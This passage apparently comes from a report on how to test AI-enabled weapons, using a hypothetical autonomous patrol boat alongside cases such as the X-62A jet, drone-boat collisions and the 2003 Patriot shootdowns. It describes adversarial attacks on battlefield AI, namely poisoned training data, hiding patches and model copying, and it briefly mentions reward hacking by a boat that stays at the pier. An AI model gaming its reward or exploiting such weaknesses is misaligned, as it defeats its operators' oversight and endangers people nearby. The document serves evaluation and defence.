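| Error | Limit and confidence | Clean trials needed | Time with one boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a civilian vessel as a target | 1 in 50, 90% | 114 by day and 114 at dusk | 6 days and 23 evenings |
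| Fails to reach its berth without help | 1 in 50, 95% | 149 patrols | 149 days |
| Passes within 50 m of another vessel | 1 in 1,000, 95% | 2,995 encounters | 300 days |
| Fires on a civilian vessel in a closed zone | 1 in 600, 99% | 2,761 by day and 2,761 at dusk | 139 days and 553 evenings |
| Fires on a civilian vessel in a zone open to normal traffic | 1 in 60,000, 99% | 276,308 by day and 276,308 at dusk | 38 years by day and 151 years at dusk |

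Live trials alone can support the limit on bad recommendations within a month and both navigation claims within a year. The boat can collect the navigation evidence in ordinary traffic with a safety crew aboard. Testing the closed-zone claim this way would be barely feasible for a navy, since several boats would have to face staged approaches every evening for months. Testing the open-zone claim with live trials alone would not be feasible.

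Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the boat makes no errors in the trials. A boat ten times better than the closed zone requires, with an error rate of 1 in 6,000, would still have a 37% chance of making at least one error in 2,761 trials. The requirement to stop 80% of attackers has the same problem. Stopping 21 staged attacks in a row would show it at 99% confidence, but a boat that stops 90% of attackers would manage this only 11% of the time. The navy should plan a longer trial that allows some misses.

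Testing the software on passing traffic may not show how it would treat vessels that stray into the closed zone. The crew of a stray vessel have missed the notice, the buoys and the launch, so they may be lost, in trouble or without a radio, and they may look much more like attackers than a passing ferry does. The navy could lock the gun, let the software watch the 200 civilian vessels that pass each day, and record which ones it would have fired on. This would produce 2,761 results in two weeks. If only real strays count, at two a day for 30 days a year, the navy would need 46 years to get that many.

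### Three assumptions that war breaks

The formula assumes that trials are independent. Twenty encounters in a day with the same ferry are closer to one trial than to 20, because the software will probably treat the ferry the same way each time. Trials are even less independent in war, because an enemy who finds a trick that works will repeat it, and it may work against every boat with the same software on the same night.

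Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated how doubt about the independence of trials affects confidence, using the example of a safety monitor in a self-driving car. Under the most sceptical view that the evidence allowed, confidence at first rose with each clean trial. If there was any doubt about independence, however, it eventually fell, because a very long clean run might only mean that the car had been driving through a long stretch of easy conditions.

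The formula also assumes that the software stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires test results that support a reliability claim to come from the same version of the software. A navy at war will want to update its boats' software whenever the enemy changes tactics, perhaps every few weeks. An agentic system that keeps memory can change without an update, and Richard and colleagues point out that testers may not have the same system from one week to the next.

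Finally, the trials must come from the conditions of use. Software engineers call the mix of situations a system meets in service its operational profile. Suppose 90% of the boat's encounters happen by day, with an error rate of 1 in 2,000, and 10% at dusk, with an error rate of 1 in 100. The overall rate is

0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00145, or about 1 in 690

This overall rate is within the limit of 1 in 600, although the rate at dusk is six times that limit. If dusk encounters rise to 20% of the total, the overall rate becomes about 1 in 417 without any change to the boat. Road traffic shifts like this by accident, but in war the enemy decides when to attack and will prefer the hour at which the boat performs worst.

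### What simulation adds

Simulation removes the limit on how many tests can be run. It is also often the only practical source of data. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) describes data from real military aircraft as scarce, costly and often classified.

An experiment with uncrewed boats shows the difference in scale. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) tested a safety filter, a run-time monitor that adjusts a boat's steering and speed just enough to keep it clear of others. Vessels started around a 64-metre circle and crossed to the far side at the same time. Coming within 3 metres of another vessel counted as a collision, and coming within 10 metres counted as a near miss.

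| Software in use | Near misses in 100,000 simulated encounters | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the road at sea | 929 | 34 |
| Safety filter | 174 | 0 |
| Both | 13 | 0 |

If the encounters were independent, zero collisions in 100,000 simulated encounters means the collision rate is below about 1 in 33,000, at 95% confidence. The researchers also checked that other vessels had approached from every direction. In the test on the water, three uncrewed boats and one with a human driver, who sometimes broke the rules on purpose, crossed the circle for about an hour. The autonomous boats avoided collisions, but an hour of crossings is far too short to confirm even a rate of 1 in 1,000. The 1 in 33,000 bound therefore applies only to the simulation, which used currents of 1 or 2 centimetres a second.

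A simulator can also leave out what matters most. *JaxNaviSim* (2026) is a maritime simulator that builds its traffic from recorded signals that ships broadcast to identify themselves. Small craft without a transmitter, which for the patrol boat are the fishing skiffs, never appear in it, so its collision rate can understate the real risk. The recorded ships also follow their original tracks whatever the simulated boat does, whereas a real skipper would swerve, stop or sound a horn.

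How good a simulator must be depends on the function being tested. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of self-driving car testing, reports that engineers from several companies described perception as especially hard to test. A simulator that is adequate for planning and control may be unsuitable for perception, because simulated reflections, materials and sensor behaviour differ from real ones. Claims about the patrol boat's navigation are therefore much better suited to simulation than claims about its ability to recognise fishing boats.

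Testers can also combine real and simulated components. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) notes that a real vehicle can interact with virtual traffic, and a real on-board computer can process simulated sensor data. The navy could send the real boat to sea and feed virtual attackers into its radar. The test would then include real waves, a real engine and real computer delays, without anyone having to drive a speedboat toward the boat's loaded gun.

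### How to check a simulator

To validate a simulator, engineers run the same situations in simulation and in reality and measure the difference. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2024), in *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection*, did this for an eight-rotor drone whose controller they had trained in simulation to hold a course in strong wind. They flew the drone five times, estimated the wind on each flight, and repeated the flights in the simulator.

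The real drone strayed about twice as far from its course as the simulated one. Coursey and colleagues then compared the spread of each measurement, such as speed and orientation, between the real and simulated flights. Orientation differed most, because the real autopilot turned the drone to face its next waypoint while the simulated drone always faced the same way. They judged that the extra deviation might not be unsafe, since the drone would stay inside a flight corridor somewhat wider than 2 metres. Five flights are few, but the study shows why a single measure of realism is not enough, since even a perfect wind model would not have corrected the error in orientation.

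There is a similar gap for fighter aircraft. The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that AI software can fly. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how teams tested that software in pure simulation, then with real hardware connected to a simulator, and finally in flight. Shield AI, one of the developers, reported in *Autonomy for the World* that simulation and real flight "do not match one-to-one". Its engineers used pilots' comments to correct the software between flights. Even the real flights only partly represented combat, because they did not include real-world sensors, jamming or uncooperative opponents.

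Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose a formal check of how confident engineers can be that the simulated and real failure rates differ by less than a chosen tolerance. In their invented example, the tolerance is 2 percentage points and the required confidence is 95%.

| Test of a self-driving car | Near misses | Rate | Confidence that the gap is below 2 points |
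|---|---|---|---|
| On the road | 17 in 500 | 3.4% | |
| In the simulator | 45 in 2,000 | 2.25% | 83% |
| In the simulator, with more runs | 102 in 4,000 | 2.55% | 91% |
| In an improved simulator | 58 in 2,000 | 2.9% | Over 95% |

More runs helped a little, but the simulator passed only after the engineers improved it. They then ran 50,000 scenarios and estimated the simulated near-miss rate at 2.7% to 3%. Given the gap they had agreed to tolerate between the simulator and reality, the real rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 5%.

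This is a serious problem for the zone function. A tolerance of 2 percentage points is 12 times the limit of 1 in 600. A useful tolerance would have to be a small fraction of that limit, and the navy would need thousands of live trials to check it, which the simulator was supposed to avoid. If the boat makes no errors in 500 live trials and none in simulation, the results agree, but they could also agree if the simulator were poor. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that engineers also need evidence about the quality of the simulator's physical models.

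### Designed experiments and coverage

Testers can also get more from each trial by choosing the conditions carefully. Suppose the navy wants to try three kinds of light, three wave heights, three types of vessel and three angles of view. There are 81 combinations, but nine trials are enough to include every possible pair of conditions:

| Trial | Light | Waves | Vessel | View |
|---|---|---|---|---|
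| 1 | Day | 0.5 m | Skiff | Bow |
| 2 | Day | 1 m | Trawler | Side |
| 3 | Day | 1.5 m | Yacht | Stern |
| 4 | Dusk | 0.5 m | Trawler | Stern |
| 5 | Dusk | 1 m | Yacht | Bow |
| 6 | Dusk | 1.5 m | Skiff | Side |
| 7 | Night | 0.5 m | Yacht | Side |
| 8 | Night | 1 m | Skiff | Stern |
| 9 | Night | 1.5 m | Trawler | Bow |

If the software always mistakes trawlers for attackers at dusk, trial 4 will reveal it. Because each condition appears in three trials, the navy can also use the same nine runs to compare day with dusk, skiffs with trawlers, and so on. This is the basic idea of a fractional factorial experiment. For continuous quantities, such as visibility, other sampling plans spread the trials evenly across the range.

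The saving depends on the assumption that three-way effects are unimportant. The nine trials include only a third of the three-way combinations, and they would miss a fault that occurs only when the boat sees a trawler from the bow at dusk. The plan also assumes that a fault appears every time its conditions do, so an error that happens once in 600 encounters with trawlers at dusk would almost certainly go unnoticed.

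Coverage does not measure how often the boat will fail in service. Zhao and colleagues stress that the remaining risk is unknown even after testers have covered every scenario on their list. To get an overall failure rate, the navy would have to measure the rate in each condition and weight it by how often that condition occurs, as in the day and dusk calculation. Each rate needs its own long series of trials. Designed experiments are therefore best for finding which conditions cause problems, so that the navy can decide where to run its expensive live trials.

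### Using earlier evidence

Before the boat's range trials begin, its makers may have tested an earlier model, run simulations and proved parts of the code correct. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the results of new trials. The assessor starts with a degree of confidence in the boat based on this evidence and updates it after each result.

The danger is that an optimistic starting point produces an optimistic answer. Salako and Muhammad use a cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a confidence a that the error rate is no higher than some engineering target t. The method then assumes the worst about everything else: a boat that meets the target only just meets it, and one that misses the target has an error rate barely above the limit b. After n clean trials, the confidence that the boat meets the limit is at least

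a(1 − t)ⁿ / [a(1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

For the zone, b is 1 in 600. Let t be 1 in 6,000. The number of clean trials needed to reach 99% confidence then depends heavily on a:

| Confidence before the trials | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,061 |
| 90% | 1,598 |
| 98% | 469 |
| 99% | 0 |

The standard formula required 2,761 trials, so weak earlier evidence doesn't reduce the number here, while strong earlier evidence removes the need for most of them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that high prior confidence could bring the testing of self-driving cars down to a feasible level. That is true, but someone has to justify the confidence. If an official is 98% sure of the boat because its predecessor spent three uneventful summers in a home port, the 469 trials are too few for a war zone. A navy could guard against this by publishing the starting confidence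 and its basis next to the final result.

An error after a long clean run means many more tests are needed, and the number calculated depends on whether the records separate types of error. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, a car's safety monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. If the analysis separates false alarms from missed dangers, the monitor needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. An analysis that treats all failures alike requires roughly a thousandth of that, which is far too optimistic. With weaker starting evidence about each type of failure, no number of correct decisions would be enough. These figures are illustrative, but the boat's log should still record whether each error was firing on a trawler or missing an attacker. A log that records only "error" could make the boat look much safer than it is.

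### Searching for failures

Testers can deliberately look for errors instead of waiting for them to turn up. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes a program that did this for a search-and-rescue drone system. The program sent commands at awkward moments, such as a request for manual control during take-off, and added sensor faults and wind. It ran 11,160 simulated tests in 248 hours.

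Only 77 runs ended in failure, and the researchers traced them to 11 apparent faults, of which eight were real and three were false alarms. The drone's developers had found just one of the eight in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. The researchers then tried six of the faults on a real drone. Four recurred, and one of these nearly caused a crash before the pilot took over. The other two did not recur because the simulator had modelled the geofence badly. The patrol boat's zone boundary is also a geofence, so its simulator could have the same problem.

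A more advanced method trains an opponent. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to steer two ships towards a third that was trying to avoid collisions. They rewarded the attacking ships for getting close and penalised sudden turns to keep their behaviour plausible. The best version of the opponent caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic situations. Testers do not need to see inside the software they are attacking, and they can reuse the trained opponent on the next version of that software.

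The 68% is not an accident rate, because ordinary ships do not try to collide. A search is also not always the best use of a test budget. If a flaw affects 1 in 1,000 ordinary encounters, a thousand random trials have a 37% chance of missing it. A search that triggers the flaw in 1 of every 100 trials will almost certainly find it within a thousand, but a search limited to situations that don't trigger it never will. Zhao and colleagues therefore reject any general claim that targeted testing beats random testing. They add that a search may find faults so rare that fixing them barely improves safety, such as the "5,000-year bugs" that made up over 60% of the bugs in a study of large IBM systems.

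That last point is much weaker for weapons. A rare combination of speed, angle and light may occur by chance once in 5,000 years, but an enemy who discovers it can recreate it repeatedly. A navy should therefore fix some faults that a car maker could reasonably leave until later.

### Camouflage, decoys and adversarial inputs

An enemy will also attack the boat's perception. Camouflage hides an attacker, and a decoy draws fire towards something harmless or towards civilians. An adversarial input is a pattern or signal designed to exploit how a particular network recognises things. It may look like decoration to a person and still change the network's output.

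Most of the evidence on such attacks comes from laboratories, where conditions are usually much tidier than on a battlefield. DARPA's *SABER* page, which describes a programme on the security of battlefield AI, lists three attacks that researchers have demonstrated: corrupting the training data, placing physical patches that hide an object, and copying a model by studying its outputs. DARPA concludes that the operational risks "remain largely unknown". They could be lower than laboratory results suggest, because spray, distance and movement may spoil a pattern that works in a laboratory, or higher, because a determined enemy may combine several weak attacks into a strong one.

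The programme aims to replace guesswork with field exercises. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced a 24-month effort in which a red team would repeatedly attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft under battlefield conditions. According to AFCEA, a US defence communications association, the schedule began with four months of planning, then nine months with four exercises. The work is still under way, and Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year contract in May that includes field tests. The exercise results do not appear to be public, so the programme has so far provided a testing method but no failure rates.

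Two parts of that method would suit the patrol boat. DARPA told bidders in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the red team would receive different amounts of information about the systems, to show how much an attacker's knowledge matters. The navy could run one series of trials against a team that has only watched the boat from a distance, and another against a team that has captured one. DARPA also said that the team must consider effects on several sensors, since the test vehicles carry more than a single camera. A pattern that fools the patrol boat's camera may not affect its radar, but this helps only if the software compares the two.

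If a red team fools the boat in 12 of 40 attempts, that does not mean the boat will fail 30% of the time in war, because the enemy might never think of the attack or might use it every time. It is more useful to report how much knowledge and how many weeks of preparation the attack required, and how close the team had to get. A commander can compare those requirements with the enemy's likely capabilities.

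### Can statistics support the highest claims?

Researchers disagree about whether testing can ever show that a very dangerous function is safe enough. Those who doubt it point to the number of trials needed. *SceML* (2021) cites Wachenfeld and Winner's estimate that a self-driving car would have to drive almost 8 billion kilometres to show, at 95% confidence, that it fails less often than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues call ultra-high reliability "unachievable through testing alone". They still think statistics can help if assessors combine test results with earlier evidence, but they consider it an open problem to find suitable evidence and express it as a probability.

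*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, by researchers in law and philosophy, goes further in suggesting that armed forces may have to give up precise estimates of risk, because AI-enabled weapons perform complex tasks in environments too unpredictable to test fully. Designers would instead accept some chance of failure and make sure that the weapon fails without causing harm. The paper also describes simulated data as problematic for high-risk weapons and favors data from actual conditions. Relying on live data would make the required number of trials harder to reach, because such data are the hardest to collect in quantity.

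Harmless failure is a good aim for the patrol boat's radio link, because the boat can detect that it has lost the link and lock its gun. It helps much less when the boat misidentifies a trawler as an attacker with high confidence, because the boat doesn't detect the error and nothing triggers the safe response. For errors like that, a navy needs a numerical failure rate to distinguish a boat that kills one crew in ten years from one that kills a crew every month.

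The dispute is partly about which claim the navy wants to make. A well-funded navy could test the claim that the boat fires on fewer than 1 in 600 civilian vessels that enter a closed zone, under specified conditions and with a specified version of the software. It could not test a claim of 1 in 60,000. Closing the zone did more to make the 1-in-600 claim testable than any statistical method did. Against an enemy who can invent new tricks, the navy can claim only that a red team with stated skills, information and time failed to push the error rate above the limit.

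A navy can also limit how much depends on the claim. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* recommends gradual deployment, in which a force first permits only the less dangerous functions. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues that gives a similar idea a statistical basis: each period of safe operation justifies a somewhat longer or wider one. The patrol boat could spend its first year recommending targets while the zone software runs with the gun locked and records what it would have done. That year would add only about 60 relevant encounters with one boat in one harbour, but about 1,200 with a fleet of 20 boats running the same software.

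## Live trials, operational tests and accidents

Armed forces test a new system in two stages. In developmental tests, engineers look for faults and measure limits while they can still change the design. In operational tests, military users operate the system under realistic conditions, including an opposing force, and an independent agency judges the results.

In a developmental test of the patrol boat, testers might send a speedboat past the camera at measured distances and record when the software labels it correctly. In an operational test, an ordinary crew would guard a real supply ship for two weeks while an opposing team tried to reach it. A boat that passes the developmental test can still fail the operational one, because its software might label 98% of vessels correctly and yet the operator might approve the wrong target when two tracks overlap on the screen. CNAS (2025), a US defence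 think tank, warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance.

Most public evidence on combat systems that use machine learning comes from developmental tests and research flights. It is therefore much more useful for explaining faults than for predicting how these systems will perform in war.

### What US guidance asks of testers

*DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, contains the main US rules for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The Pentagon office that issued it lost much of its staff in 2025.

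The manual's most useful rule is that testers must keep an independent set of data that the developers never see. Developers train a model on one set of examples, tune it on another, and measure it on a third that they share with the testers. The independent set has to represent real operations, allow for faulty inputs and contain examples unlike those used in training. Without it, developers could keep adjusting the boat's software until it did well on familiar pictures, and nobody would know how it handled new ones.

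No item in the independent set may appear in the others, but a programme could follow that rule and still get a misleading result. Suppose a camera films one trawler for ten minutes, and the developers train on half the frames while the testers keep the other half. The sets have no frame in common, but the test mostly measures whether the software has memorised that trawler. A navy should divide the data by vessel and by day.

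Testers must also examine the crew and the machine together. They assess how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope. They also assess whether users notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. On the patrol boat, testers could blur the camera feed without warning and time how long the operator keeps accepting recommendations.

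The manual also requires testers to try poisoned training data, inputs designed to evade recognition, and attempts to extract information from the model. The programme manager must give testers access to the training data and set criteria that will trigger new tests after fielding. The manual sets no acceptable failure rate or minimum number of trials, so each programme has to choose its own.

The manual also leaves out reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types of AI until test procedures for them mature. That is a large gap, because developers used reinforcement learning to train the software that has flown a US fighter in mock combat. If developers had trained the patrol boat's steering software the same way, its testers could use the manual only as a loose guide.

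Guidance for developmental tests is broader but not binding. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) also postpones a full treatment of reinforcement learning, but it asks testers to look for reward hacking, in which software earns a high score in training without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a boat that loses points for every near miss might learn to stay at the pier.

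The guidebook's main advice is to measure average and worst-case performance separately. An aircraft usually behaves smoothly within its limits, and engineers know from physics to expect trouble near the speed of sound. A learned model can fail at scattered points in the middle of its range, and engineers usually have no theory to predict where. Testers using designed experiments tend to overestimate how predictable such a model is, because they assume its performance changes smoothly between tested conditions. The patrol boat might recognise a trawler at 400 and 800 metres but mistake it for an attacker at 600. The guidebook recommends looking for such failures with adversarial searches in which each result determines the next test.

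A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), followed in September. It estimates that weather, terrain, traffic and enemy action could easily combine into billions or trillions of situations, so complete testing before deployment is often impossible. No single method provides enough evidence, and testing should continue after the force has accepted the system, with constant monitoring and red-team attacks.

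Continued testing after fielding is realistic, but it exposes the people around the system to undiscovered faults. A navy that relies on such testing for a patrol boat should decide beforehand which results would take the boat out of service, because commanders who have depended on it for months might find reasons to keep it.

### A fighter jet flown by learning software

The X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI software can fly, has one of the best-documented records. In December 2022, two programmes shared 12 flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. One programme's software agents fought a simulated enemy beyond visual range, while the other's practised dogfighting against computer-generated opponents. Engineers could swap agents in minutes and fly a corrected version within hours.

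DARPA's dogfighting programme, Air Combat Evolution, involved 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). In September 2023 the programme's jet flew against a crewed F-16, starting with defensive manoeuvres and working up to nose-to-nose attacks. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, which left little more than a second before a collision if that was their closing speed.

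DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the team tested the agents against requirements to stay within the jet's limits, avoid the ground and other aircraft, obey combat training rules, respect weapon engagement zones and keep a clear line of fire. Most of these are negative requirements, and testing them in a live jet is demanding. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the programme manager declined to say who won the dogfights because the results were classified. The magazine also places the 21 flights before the dogfights, while the official total appears to include the dogfights.

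Safety pilots aboard could disconnect the agent but never had to during the dogfights. This is weaker evidence of the agent's safety because automatic safety trips also protected the jet. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that the team left these trips unchanged while it let "completely unproven robots" fly. As a result, no test carried more risk than ordinary F-16 flying. Kohler doesn't report how many times the trips activated, and an agent that set them off often could still have finished without a pilot disconnecting it.

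The navy should count every time the monitor or the safety crew intervenes on the patrol boat. If the boat stays off the rocks only because the monitor keeps correcting it, its navigation software is poor.

The 21 flights also cannot yield a single failure rate, because the team changed an average of nearly 5,000 lines of software per flight. They were far more useful for finding the causes of problems. In early simulations, agents consistently beat human pilots, but the simulator had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, and the team had to add one before live flights. Shield AI reports that pilots found its agent too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot and suggested limiting its closing speed according to range. Engineers put that limit into its training.

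*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a run-time monitor that the jet carried in September 2024. The software blends a pilot's commands with those of a backup controller as the aircraft nears a limit. Human pilots deliberately tried to push the jet past its limits, and the software passed all 14 test points. This is a good way to test a monitor, but 14 points are few, and a person may not try everything that a learned agent would.

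The Have Remy project flew at least five agents on about six flights in autumn 2025 to see whether software trained in simplified, randomised simulations could evade simulated missiles in a real jet. According to Aerospace America, the agents mostly rolled and pulled or weaved, as the crews expected, but one surprised its crew by banking right and pushing the nose over to turn left, which lifted them out of their seats.

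The participants agreed that what the agents learned in simulation had carried over to flight. They did not judge the project by how many missiles the agents avoided, because some scenarios were impossible to survive. That was reasonable for testing a training method, but it does not show how well the agents would protect a jet in combat.

Tests in April 2026 brought the trials closer to real use by giving an agent live data from an infrared sensor. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes the jet intercepting an airborne target by itself. Lockheed Martin (2026) counts 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* identifies the target as a T-38 training jet. The count comes from the sensor's manufacturer and is not a success rate. Even if no attempt failed, 27 successes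 would show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10. All 27 intercepts also involved the same type of target, so they provide little evidence of how the agent would handle another.

### Collaborative combat aircraft

The US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets, called collaborative combat aircraft, to fly alongside its crewed fighters. DefenseScoop reports that flight tests began in August 2025 for General Atomics' YFQ-42A and in October 2025 for Anduril's YFQ-44A. FlightGlobal reports that in February 2026 each prototype flew with mission software from another company, Collins Aerospace on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI on the YFQ-44A. Shield AI announced that its software had completed every test point, including mid-flight mission changes.

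On 6 April a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company's president told Aviation Week that the autopilot was a new, high-performance design. Flights resumed on 21 May after a joint review and a software correction.

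The published cause of the crash was in the aircraft's flight-control software, and the crash happened long before any choice of target arose. A navy that spent its whole test budget on target recognition could lose the patrol boat to a similar mistake. The boat's weight and balance change as it burns fuel and fires ammunition, so testers should try it with full tanks and magazines, with empty ones, and with a wrong value in the software.

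An Air Force colonel, Timothy Helfrich, told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", meaning that it is better to lose an aircraft over the desert than to discover the fault in combat. CNAS makes a related case for changing test safety rules, since uncrewed systems pose a different risk to human life when they fail than crewed ones do. The argument is sound if the test area is empty and the programme can spare the prototypes, so it would not justify the same approach in a harbour.

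The U.S. Air Force announced contracts to develop and produce the aircraft on 17 June and a live-fire test on 15 July, when a YFQ-44A launched a real AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports a similar shot from the YFQ-42A's internal weapons bay over the Mojave Desert.

Such a shot can show that the missile leaves the aircraft safely and that the launch systems work together. There was nothing in the sky for the aircraft's sensors to recognise, so the July test could not show whether they would tell an enemy fighter from an airliner. The Air Force also emphasised that people kept oversight of weapon release, so the test provides no evidence about a machine choosing its own targets.

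The tests have since become more realistic. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported in September that the drones were due to join crewed aircraft in an exercise called Emerald Flag. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reports that an F-22 pilot took tactical control of a YFQ-44A in flight in October. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) describes several drones flying together in November and practising air combat beyond visual range. Each announcement establishes that something worked at least once, but a commander deciding whether to rely on the drones would also need to know how many attempts it took.

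### Drone boats off California

The closest real counterparts to the patrol boat had serious accidents in the summer of 2025. Reuters reported that a drone boat stalled off the California coast during a US Navy test in July. While officials tried to fix the software, another drone boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. The boats came from two competitors, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the stalled boat as adrift and the other as approaching at high speed.

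Weeks earlier, in a separate Navy test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) lists software faults, failed communications and human error among the causes, and cites poor coordination between the boats' onboard systems and external software.

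The collision exposes a weakness in the patrol boat's fail-safe state. The patrol boat's lights and horn warn a human skipper, but a drone boat without a microphone cannot detect the horn, and its camera may not recognise the lights. The patrol boat should therefore also broadcast a fault message that other uncrewed boats can read. Testers should then stop one boat in front of another, preferably one from a different manufacturer, and see whether the moving boat avoids the stopped one.

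The towing accident calls for another requirement, that the engine must not respond to the autonomy software while the boat is under tow. This requirement is easy to overlook because towing is not part of any mission. People work closest to an uncrewed boat when they launch, tow, refuel and repair it, so a sudden movement is most likely to hurt someone then.

These two accidents suggest specific tests, but judging how dangerous the boats were overall also requires knowing how many hours they spent at sea. Two accidents in 50 hours would be alarming, but two in 50,000 might compare well with crewed boats.

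### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Official inquiries into the Patriot accidents of the Iraq war explain how several weaknesses combined in a weapon that had been in service for years. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry examined the loss of the Tornado on 23 March, and the British defence ministry published its findings in 2004.

The jet's flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radar missile. The board found those criteria too broad because they covered anti-radar missiles from around the world instead of concentrating on the ones Iraq was known to have. The table lists other contributing conditions from the inquiry and, for each, a trial that would expose a similar weakness in the patrol boat.

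| Condition in 2003 | Trial for the patrol boat |
|---|---|
| Broad criteria made a returning jet look like a missile | Run the firing rule on recordings of all the local traffic, including pilot launches and lifeboats |
| The jet did not answer an electronic identification request, probably because its equipment had lost power | Send in a friendly launch with its transponder switched off |
| The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked the wider air picture | Give the operator only the boat's own camera and radar |
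| The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system | Use an ordinary crew, with the usual training and a realistic time limit |

The navy should also test these conditions together. An operator may cope with a friendly boat's dead transponder when a separate radar picture is available, or without that picture when every friendly vessel identifies itself. The Tornado's crew died when both protections failed at the same time. The board thought that if the Patriot crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

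Ten days later, on 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes interference between Patriot radars, which were operating unusually close together during the advance on Baghdad, as a possible cause. After the Tornado accident, crews had kept their launchers on standby so that no missile could launch until a person acted. When a commander ordered the launchers made ready, the battery was still in automatic mode, and it fired.

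The officer may have meant only to prepare the launchers, but in that mode preparing them was enough to fire them. If unlocking the patrol boat's gun and authorising it to shoot are separate decisions, the controls should require a separate action for each in every mode, and testers should try each command in each mode.

In 2005, a Defense Science Board task force advising the Pentagon reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It found that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but Patriot had engaged only nine ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 coalition aircraft flights.

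With those numbers, a computer that recognised all nine missiles and mistook only 1 in 5,000 friendly flights for a missile would have raised about eight false alarms, so almost half of its warnings would have concerned friendly aircraft. A crew that had been told, accurately, that the computer was right about 99.98% of friendly flights could still have been wrong to trust a warning.

The patrol boat has the same problem. Its limit of 1 in 600 in the closed zone allows for one mistaken attack in ten years. If the boat also fires on three real attackers in that time, one in four of its engagements will be against civilians. The boat would meet its requirement, but a commander who knew only the 1 in 600 figure would badly underestimate the chance that the boat is firing on civilians when it opens fire.

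Better testing alone might not have prevented the accidents. According to the task force, the electronic identification equipment had already performed poorly in many training exercises. Armed forces knew about this weakness and went to war without fixing it. A test report should therefore name who is responsible for fixing each serious fault and state whether the system may operate until it is fixed.

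The overall rate of two shootdowns in 41,000 flights, about 1 in 20,000, may greatly understate the danger to a friendly aircraft that encounters an active battery, because most of those flights never came near one. Estimating that danger requires knowing how many friendly aircraft flew within a battery's reach, on a path that resembled a missile's, without being shot down. That number could be far smaller than 41,000.

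### Autonomous guidance in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides conditions that no test range can reproduce, with constant jamming and an enemy who adapts within weeks. Small attack drones often lose contact with their pilots on the last part of the flight, where hills and buildings block the signal and jammers are strongest. Several manufacturers therefore sell guidance that keeps a drone heading for a target its pilot has already selected. Because a person selects the target, such a drone is semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09.

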